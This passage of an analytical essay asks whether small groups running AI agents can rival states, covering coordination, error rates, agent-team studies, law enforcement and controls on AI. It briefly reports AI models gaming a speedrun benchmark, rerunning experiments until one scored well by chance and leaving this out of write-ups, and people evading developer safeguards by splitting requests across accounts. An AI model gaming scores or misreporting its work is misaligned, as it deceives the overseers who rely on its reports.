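Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in rare cases with little data and in work that depends on reading faces and voices, though they expect this advantage to shrink. They also point out that the process can work in reverse, because local managers can use a head office's knowledge to run things themselves if it becomes easy to copy. A small group could benefit in the same way, but only if it can get a copy. Walmart's sales data is easy to copy, but an outsider can't use it unless Walmart shares it or somebody steals it.

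## Can a few people direct thousands of AI agents?

A small group that has the money, the model and the data still has to turn its agents' work into something useful. It can probably do this when the job splits into separate pieces and a computer can check the results. If the pieces depend on one another, or if only a person can judge them, the group's members may soon run out of time to coordinate and review the work.

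### Why large projects are hard to run

If all *n* members of a project have to talk to one another, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, and the 8,743 people at Bletchley Park at the end of 1944 would have made 38 million. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because existing members have to stop work to teach the new ones.

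Organisations reduce communication by having staff report to managers, who pass on only what others need to know. But managers cost money, and some information gets lost. Managers also have to supervise people whose aims differ from the organisation's and who might, for example, hide a mistake or let a rival department fail.

Secrecy makes supervision much harder. *The terrorist's dilemma*, by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, examines how terrorist groups control their members and how this can expose them to governments. Even people who share a cause may disagree about tactics or keep some of the group's money. Without receipts and weekly reports, a leader may never learn that a member kept the money meant for a van, but the police may find those records. Shapiro's evidence includes terrorists' internal documents, many of which governments had captured.

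Every new member is also a possible informer. If each has a 1% chance of giving the group away in a year, independently of the others, a group of five has about a 5% chance of exposure and a group of 100 has a 63% chance.

### What agents change

If five people run a thousand agents, only those five could inform on the group. They don't have to recruit the agents or share the proceeds with them, and they can copy a well-instructed agent instead of training another. A ruler could benefit in the same way by using agents to replace officials who might refuse an order. Rented agents leave records with the developer, but the group can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

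Agents still have to communicate, and one agent learns what another has done only by reading a message or a shared file. Each message takes tokens to write and read, and leaves out most of what the sender had worked out.

Agents also still need supervision. They don't embezzle, but they make mistakes and sometimes take shortcuts that look like success. Checking on them mostly takes time, whereas a covert group that checks on its human members creates evidence for the police.

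### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake spoils it. If each step goes right 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step job at that reliability still succeeds only about 37% of the time.

Checks and retries change this greatly. The table assumes that each step succeeds 99% of the time, that a check follows every step, and that the agent retries once if the check finds a mistake. It also assumes that the check never rejects good work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

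| Share of mistakes the check finds | Chance that all 100 steps go right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 99% |

A check that finds nine mistakes in ten helps about as much as making the agent ten times as reliable. This assumes that a second attempt will usually fix the mistake, which is optimistic because an agent that misunderstood its instructions will probably misunderstand them again. Even then, a good check would stop the job before anyone relied on the result.

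Checking only at the end can also work. If each attempt at the job has a 37% chance of success, ten separate attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success. But the group has to be able to tell which attempt succeeded.

### Who reads the results?

People are slow at checking work. If agents produce 1,000 results a day and each result takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours each day, which would require 21 people working eight-hour days. A group of five that did nothing else could review 240 results a day.

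The group could review a sample instead. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 results are bad. Two people can read about 100 results a day, but if they choose them at random, they will find only about five of the bad ones. They would find many more if another AI chose what they read. If it flags 90% of the bad results and 5% of the good ones, they have about 93 results to read, and only five bad ones go unread.

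Using AI to review AI work succeeds only if the reviewer doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, which is a risky assumption when both are the same model. Software developers already take some of this risk. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that people at the leading AI companies increasingly use AI to write code, write tests for it and check it.

The work that people still have to do limits how much agents can help. If people must do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast agents can make them only ten times as productive. To match the 1,939 people on the Bombe project, ten people would need a 194-fold gain, so agents would have to do about 99.5% of the work, including most of the checking. OpenAI's researchers may be reaching this limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that tasks that are hard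 to automate could constrain progress as they take up more of the researchers' time.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. In the others, the agents debated, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Every arrangement had the same computing budget, so each agent in a larger team could do less thinking. The table shows the success rate for a single agent and the percentage change from that rate for the best and worst kinds of team.

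| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams of agents did no better than single agents. They did well at financial analysis because one agent could study the news while another read a company's filings and a third looked at its operations. But to make a wall in Minecraft, an agent only has to look up the recipe, arrange the blocks and craft the wall. One team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used much of its budget on messages.

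Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent at tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Of the patterns Kim and colleagues found, this one held up best under stricter statistical tests. It suggests that better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks. But better models also make harder tasks worth attempting, and there a single agent may fail and a team may help again.

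Having a coordinator check the work reduced the damage from mistakes. On one measure, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. The measure estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. The failure rate itself rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Most of these teams had no more than four agents, and the largest had nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents, which built web applications such as an online shop and a library system. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, but the number per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues treat as the most efficient size. Tokens per agent is a doubtful measure of efficiency, because dividing one program among more agents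 could lower the figure even if the extra agents contributed little.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy based on Brooks's idea of a "surgical team". A coordinating agent gave each of the others a specialised role and limited which of them could communicate with one another. Quality and token use were similar to those of existing systems, but the work took longer.

None of these experiments came close to using a thousand agents, and their models are no longer the best available. A thousand agents also wouldn't all need to share one conversation. Large offices divide their staff into many small teams, and some jobs need hardly any contact between them. The agent that identified anonymous Hacker News users, for example, worked on one person at a time, so a thousand copies of it would need little coordination. A national budget is much harder to divide up, because each ministry's share depends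 on what the others get. A small group therefore has a better chance of matching a state at a task like tracing people than at planning a national budget.

### Leaving agents to work alone

A group with too little time to check every step might give an agent a whole project and check only the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried this with questions from two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the work as if it were a submission to a leading conference.

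The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments that kept failing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their co-authors beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

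The two agents failed mostly through poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised successive drafts and found many of the faults that human experts later found, but such checks are much less useful if the agent doesn't know what to do about a bad result. These agents mainly added caveats when they needed to start again.

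Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. They may also have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same problems when they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its "ultra" mode, which delegates work, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). In that experiment, at least, delegation did not make up for the lack of judgement.

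Epoch AI's researchers had a similar result in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. The researchers had to check every result, and a small group without experts might have believed the write-ups.

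*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that tests by METR suggest the best AI models can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Task lengths also look much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

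AI companies still rely heavily on people to direct their agents. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), although AI wrote most of the company's production code. If a small group's agents needed as much help and made 1,000 changes a day, people would have to work on about 880 of them.

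Agents that need help can still save a lot of time. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both companies employ many experts who can recognise a bad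 result, so their progress is weak evidence of what five people could do with the same agents.

### Why cheap checks matter

Agents have done far better in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that the disproof came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had found the core of another disproof without human input. In November, a start-up's AI system proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run, and that proof also came with a Lean certificate.

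A computer rejects a Lean proof if even one step is invalid, so mistakes can't accumulate unnoticed, whereas a research project can go on for days after a bad decision without anyone noticing. The agents can also fail very often and still be useful. If only one attempt in a hundred produced a valid proof, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the computer would discard the failures with almost no effort. If the 300 attempts were research papers that each took an expert a day to assess, finding the good ones would take more than a working year.

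Easy checks also help developers improve the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is much easier when a computer can recognise success. Newsroom America cites reinforcement learning as a reason for AI's gains in programming and mathematics, but notes that it is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue.

Some research can also be scored automatically. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. These agents could measure whether an idea had worked, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study first had to decide what would count as an answer.

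But agents can exploit a flawed score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 achieved the best result so far at training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible, but also gamed the rules. A proof checker is much harder to exploit, though somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted to prove.

A small group can make better use of its agents if it can turn its problem into one where a computer can score the answers. This is easy for codebreaking but much harder for foreign policy. If a group invented a score for plans to end a war, the agents might find a plan that scored well but would fail in practice.

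### What agents cannot supply

METR (2026) notes that its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most human tasks that take months involve collaboration. Even an agent that could do any self-contained task could not do everything a state's employees do.

Some of that work is physical, as it was even at Bletchley Park. An agent can order a spare part for a broken machine, but a person has to fit it unless the group has suitable robots.

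Agents also have no legal authority. An agent could write a perfect tax demand, but nobody would have to pay it. Agents can't take legal responsibility for a contract either, so a person or company has to, and a court can enforce the contract against them.

The group also needs help from people outside it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that even if agents become better researchers, the need to collect data from real-world experiments could slow them down. A medical trial, for example, needs patients who agree to take part and doctors willing to treat them. Agents can write to thousands of people and may be very persuasive, but those people can still refuse.

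A group can hire people to do what its agents can't, but this brings back the trade-off that Shapiro describes. If five conspirators hire 95 workers, the group is back to 100 people, which had a 63% chance of exposure in the earlier example. They could lower that risk by hiding the purpose of the work from the workers, as Bletchley Park did with most of its staff, but they would then have to explain the job without revealing its purpose.

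## Can states still enforce the law against people with powerful AI?

States can probably still catch and punish most people who use AI for ordinary crimes, because offenders have homes, bank accounts and accomplices. Crimes so harmful that even one success would be a disaster are much harder to deal with, because stopping 99 in 100 of them would not be enough. Governments also have some control over AI through the companies that run models and make chips, but most of that control ends once somebody downloads an open-weight model.

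### Catching an offender

Suppose a woman uses AI agents to break into a tax office's computers and wipe out her debt. The state has to notice that the records are wrong, work out who changed them, lock her out, and convict and punish her. AI can help either side at every step.

| Step | How AI helps the offender | How AI helps the state |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Writes convincing false records and spreads activity over many invented identities | Reads every transaction, log or camera feed instead of a sample |
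| Attributing | Disguises writing styles and designs intricate chains of payments | Matches writing, payments and movements across different records |
| Stopping | Looks for another way in when the first one closes | Finds and repairs flaws, and spots an attack in time to block it |
| Punishing | Drafts endless appeals and helps to hide assets | Prepares cases faster |

AI changes arrest, trial and imprisonment less than the earlier stages of law enforcement. A model can draft an indictment in minutes, but police officers still have to find the suspect and a judge still has to hear the case. This slows the state down, but it also means that someone in prison can't get out by buying more computing power for AI.

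In the standard economic account of crime, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, the threat of prison deters her if

*p* × *S* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *S* is how severe the punishment is and *G* is what she expects to gain, all in the same units. The chance of punishment depends on every step. Suppose that a state detects half of all frauds, identifies the offender in half of those cases, arrests half of the people it identifies and convicts 80% of the people it arrests. Then *p* is 10%, and deterring a fraud worth €10,000 takes a penalty worth more than €100,000. If invented identities cut the success of attribution from a half to a tenth, *p* falls to 2% and the penalty has to exceed €500,000. Even perfect detection would only bring *p* back up to 4%.

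A state can't keep raising penalties to make up for a lower chance of catching offenders. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence.

Agents also let one person commit a crime such as fraud many times over, which increases the offender's total gain. But each fraud can leave evidence. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the offender, someone who commits 1,000 frauds has a 63% chance of being exposed.

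The threat of punishment does not deter people who expect to die in their attack, and it does very little to deter people in a country that won't extradite them. The state has to rely on stopping these offenders before they do harm.

### Courts full of AI-written claims

In the third of his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond predicts that AI-assisted lawsuits will overwhelm American courts between 2032 and 2035. Some of these lawsuits seem to have been filed already. He also expects some regulators to receive so many requests that they can't serve anyone, as in a denial-of-service attack. He thinks the tax audit rate will collapse as AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated.

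For two decades, people representing themselves accounted for about 11% of American federal civil cases, excluding cases brought by prisoners. The figure reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged only one complaint from before AI use became widespread.

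The growth was in cases such as consumer credit disputes, where much of the work is telling a story in the proper form. Patent cases, which take sustained expertise, saw hardly any. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that it was. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that rising consumer debt and defaults could also have brought more people to court without a lawyer.

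*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study of about 2.8 million filings, found that plaintiffs without lawyers filed 55% more cases per quarter after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while total civil filings rose by only 2.9%. Complaints that seemed to be AI-written cited more law than the others but were dismissed more often (61.1% compared with 53.6%).

Even a hopeless case takes court time, though, and self-represented litigants usually need more help from the judge. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses, orders and hearings in the first 180 days of these cases. By mid-2025 the total per court was 158% above its average before AI. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal district judge in Minnesota, has called the surge an existential threat, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. That seems too strong for a 2.9% rise in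 filings, but judges would have good reason to worry if self-represented cases kept growing at this rate.

State courts handle nearly all American cases, and AI may be even more common there. A Stanford study found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Many of those plaintiffs might have sued anyway. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that claims against employers in Britain rose by 39% in a year, while the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000. The backlog had reached about 70,000 by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), but judges described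 the evidence that AI was making claims more complex as anecdotal.

Other public bodies have the same problem. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, warns in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that authorities are receiving more, and more complicated, requests for official information, some of which misquote the law. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for similar surges in 12 countries. They considered 2,288 services and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable source had blamed AI. In 87% of these, people had simply used AI to write legally sophisticated text cheaply. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

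Most of these cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith, so they are only indirect evidence about enforcement. The most relevant come from the Netherlands, where homeowners use AI to object to the official valuations of their property. If enough taxpayers contested every assessment, a tax office would need far more staff to collect the same money. Delay would also weaken deterrence, because people worry less about a fine in five years than one next month.

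Governments can quickly defend themselves against floods of paperwork. The Dutch government stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain objections, Japan blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address, and Australia considered charging for information requests. In a quarter of the cases, officials adopted AI tools themselves. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the floods do not yet pose a severe operational risk to governments, and that fees, limits and identity checks would probably contain most of them. These measures mainly hurt people who are poor or bad with computers, and courts can't use them freely because courts have a duty to hear cases. Still, the measures make it unlikely that a small group could paralyse a government just by sending it paperwork.

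### Hidden names and hidden money

People can also use AI to avoid the state's attention, by inventing identities or complicating their finances. Bullock and colleagues expect this to be one side of an arms race over legibility, which is how easily the state can identify and track people.

An invented person is of little use until a bank, landlord or government office accepts them, and the state largely decides what proof of identity these must ask for. If AI makes scanned passports worthless as proof, the state can require a digital identity that people have to collect in person. Bullock and colleagues suggest combining biometric data, behaviour and cryptography, and letting people reveal only the part of their identity that a transaction requires. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some kind of digital identity system, according to Schmitz and colleagues, though the quality varies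 enormously. Such systems are good at detecting invented people but much less useful against real people who lend their names for money, like Mr Cole, the front man in the earlier example.

AI may help the state find hidden money more than it helps tax evaders hide it. Complicated finances have long protected the rich from scrutiny. Bullock and colleagues describe an automated American system that selects for audit people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for a computer to check by fixed rules. A more capable AI could work through the returns of high earners too. Hammond expects AI accountants to respond with even more convoluted partnerships, but the state also has the advantage of writing the rules. American courts can already disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to avoid tax, however ingenious it is.

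### Near-perfect enforcement

AI could instead make enforcement almost complete. As Bullock and colleagues point out, the police usually look at security camera footage only after someone reports a crime, while a model could watch every camera all the time. States could then enforce existing laws more strictly and monitor things that nobody used to check.

Bullock and colleagues give the example of a Tesla recall in 2022. Drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal, but police seldom act on it. Tesla's driver-assistance software did the same, and because the behaviour was in software, the regulator could see it and object to every instance. Bullock and colleagues say the cars learned to do this from data on human driving, but the recall notice describes a feature that Tesla built in deliberately, which let cars through at up to 5.6 miles an hour.

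This makes the case more useful as evidence about control than about surveillance. Tesla removed the feature from nearly 54,000 cars with a software update, without police having to stop any drivers. The regulator needed only one company to cooperate. Enforcement would have been much harder if each owner had been running a private copy of the software that Tesla couldn't change.

Perfect enforcement would also cause problems. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officers to use their judgement, so a speed limit becomes stricter in practice when a camera penalises drivers for exceeding it by even one mile an hour. Bullock and colleagues hope perfect enforcement would push governments to repeal bad rules, but they also fear oppression. A state that can monitor everything to catch criminals can use the same ability to repress its critics just as easily.

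Some limits on enforcement are deliberate. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. American police have generally needed a warrant for a person's mobile phone location history since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018. A legislature could relax rules like these after a serious attack, so they limit how a state uses AI now more than what it could do with it.

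### When one success is too many

Stopping 99% of attempts would be an excellent record against burglary, but it can leave a serious risk when a single success could kill many people. Suppose that ten people want to release a deadly virus, and that the state has a 99% chance of stopping each of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100 such people it is 63%, and to reduce it to 10% the state would have to stop each of them 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice, the police might learn from early attempts, or several attackers might get through the same gap.

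Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a simple model of the harm from catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

Deterrence reduces the number of attempted attacks, police work reduces the share that succeed, and vaccines or backup systems reduce the harm each successful attack does. Expected harm is the product of these three factors, so modest changes in each can combine into a large one. If AI doubled the number of attempts and tripled the success rate, expected harm would rise sixfold even if successful attacks became no more severe.

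Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempted attacks and their success rate. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because attackers still face physical obstacles. They don't estimate the size of these changes, so the increase in risk could be very small. Their judgements also depend on dangerous groups getting sufficiently capable AI.

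Kempkey and colleagues also give some evidence that ordinary state weakness matters a great deal. Roughly nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98% of deaths from terrorism, occur in countries already in conflict. In Mexico, drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Human skill in using drones, rather than AI, had spread among such groups so far. Terrorism can also weaken states, so the figures don't show that weak enforcement causes all of this violence. But groups in such places clearly didn't need advanced AI to defy the state.

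Even a few offenders can change the rules for everyone else. In his first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's idea of minority rule, in which a small group that won't compromise determines what the majority does. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. Hammond expects misuse of AI to be similarly rare, yet to lead more and more places to screen people as airports do. He thinks America overreacted to the September 11 attacks, and notes that fear of flying may have caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year.

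People accept a peanut ban because they give up almost nothing, but they would give up a lot under a ban on capable AI. Minority rule is therefore a better reason to expect cheap, unobtrusive monitoring than to expect prohibition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning furthest in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through a common material. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless we leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes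 that almost everyone condemns, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always want to cause such devastation.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but if it is, deterrence is not enough, and states would need to stop nearly every attempt in advance. He describes a device that everyone would wear, which would send video and sound to an AI for analysis, and he accepts that a tyrant could use such a system. The case for anything so drastic depends on whether AI puts destruction within the reach of almost anyone. The laboratory trial of 2025 gives some reason for doubt, though later models might do better.

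Monitoring everyone also produces many false alarms. In the earlier example of a country of 50 million people, 50 had both the skill and the wish to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a monitoring system flags 99% of those 50 and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 50,000 people, of whom only one in a thousand would be dangerous. Investigating that many people used to be impossible, but at $100 per AI-written dossier it would cost about $5 million, which any government could afford. Nearly all the dossiers would be about innocent people, however, and if the earlier experiment is any guide, almost every one would contain a mistake.

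### Does more AI favour attack or defence?

If attackers and defenders both get more powerful tools, either could benefit. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to study what happens when both sides increase their investment together. They find that growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A small defensive budget leaves gaps, and a stronger attacker is better at finding them. A large enough budget lets the defender close them all. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built against Germany but did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940, and France might have been safer if both countries had spent twice as much.

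Suppose, for example, that a software program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find any given one. The defender repairs every flaw it finds.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one such flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
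| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. But an attacker who needs only one flaw remains almost certain to find one until the defender has found nearly all of them. War on the Rocks says the defender will eventually discover every vulnerability, but that could take a long time if programmers or their AI agents keep adding code with new flaws.

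Defenders who find a flaw still have to fix it. As the exploits for Firefox showed, an attacker can study a repair before users have installed it. A tax office with twenty-year-old software may be slow to install repairs.

The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it may apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence. Defence also looks difficult in biology, because researchers can't repair everyone's immune system the way they repair a program, and a new vaccine takes months to reach people. A state might therefore reasonably plan to get through a dangerous period in cyberspace by using AI to repair its systems faster than attackers can break them, but it would be unwise to rely on the same plan against a biological virus.

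### Controlling the AI itself

Instead of chasing offenders, a state can try to keep dangerous AI away from them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium, a scarce input that governments learned to track. They recommend monitoring the sale and location of advanced chips, protecting the parameters of the best models from theft, and giving AI companies incentives to detect and block malicious users. States or companies could use these controls:

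| Control | Whom it covers | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers monitor their users and ban some of them | Anyone using a model on the developer's servers | People who disguise their purpose, or run their own model |
| Developers give sensitive abilities only to customers they have vetted | Anyone who wants those abilities from that developer | Impostors, and people with another model that has the same abilities |
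| Cloud companies check customers' identities | Anyone renting chips, including for open-weight models | People who own their chips, use a front or rent in a lax country |
| Governments control chip sales | Buyers of advanced chips, especially in bulk | People who need only a few chips, or old ones |

Monitoring by developers is the most precise of these controls, because the developer can see what each user asks for. It can recognise an attack in preparation, refuse to help, close the account and tell the police. It can also refuse legitimate users or help dangerous ones by mistake, since a request to find flaws in a program may come from a thief or from the program's owner. Most of the novices in the biology experiment had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Someone could also divide a project into harmless-looking pieces and send them through several accounts.

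Vetted access deals with part of this problem. A developer can release a model to the public without its most dangerous capabilities and offer those capabilities to organizations that have proved who they are, such as hospitals and security companies. This lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have equally good tools. It also gives private companies a lot of control over who may defend themselves, and a small charity or a poor country may find it hard to qualify.

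Cloud companies know less than developers do about how their customers use AI. They can see that a customer has rented 100 chips, but not necessarily what the chips are doing. Checking the customer's identity therefore does little to detect a crime, but it can help police find out who committed one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A year later President Trump revoked an executive order that part of the proposal was based on.

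Chip controls work best against large projects. American export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, which makes it harder for organisations there to train frontier models. A small group that only wants to run a model needs far fewer chips, and for some purposes, such as the disinformation campaigns that Puri studied, old ones are enough. Small groups are harder to stop by controlling chips than by controlling uranium, because one chip can run a useful model, while a few grams of uranium aren't enough for a bomb. Companies have also already sold millions of chips.

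Current law puts most of the responsibility on developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act does not require developers to check who their users are, but its voluntary code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a precaution.

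In the United States, Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier models by early December 2026. California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. Using AI to break into a computer or build a weapon is already a crime under older federal and California laws, so the difficulty is in catching the person, and new offences would add little.

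Most of these controls fail once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer can no longer monitor or ban them, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The AI Act covers open-weight models that pose a systemic risk, and the Commission could order a developer to stop offering one in Europe, but that wouldn't delete the copies people already have. The developer also couldn't update those copies remotely, as Tesla can with its cars. Stopping future releases would take agreement between countries, since Chinese developers make GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two of the best open-weight models.

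Identity checks and chip controls can still affect people who use these models, but only if they need many chips. A group trying to match a ministry's output would have to buy or rent enough hardware for somebody to notice, but a person using one graphics card to look for a flaw in one program would not. The remaining controls therefore hinder groups trying to match a state's output more than they hinder people trying to cause disruption.

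Controls on closed models can still give defenders time, because open-weight models are at least six months behind closed ones at cyber tasks. If developers give new abilities to defenders first, they have at least that long to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that is equally good at finding them. Software companies can repair many flaws in six months, but many of the hospitals and town councils that use their products take longer to install an update.

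## What have individuals and small groups done with AI so far?

By late 2026, people working alone or in small groups had used AI to match states at a few specific tasks, mainly reading old ciphers and stealing data from badly defended organisations. No known case comes close to matching a state overall. Some of the data thefts also count as disruption, though lone hackers were breaking into government computers long before AI could help them. AI has made propaganda much cheaper, but there is little evidence that it has helped small groups persuade or kill more people.

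### Old ciphers and new proofs

In autumn 2026, Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model broke the cipher in six hours, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), while work by hand could have taken weeks. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Church had only a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which normally takes two specialists.

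Church said he had to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He spent some evenings going over the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to check it. Tomokiyo says that since mid-September people have used AI to crack most of the ciphers on the list. Some of the rest may stay unsolved for years, because AI has less related material to work from.

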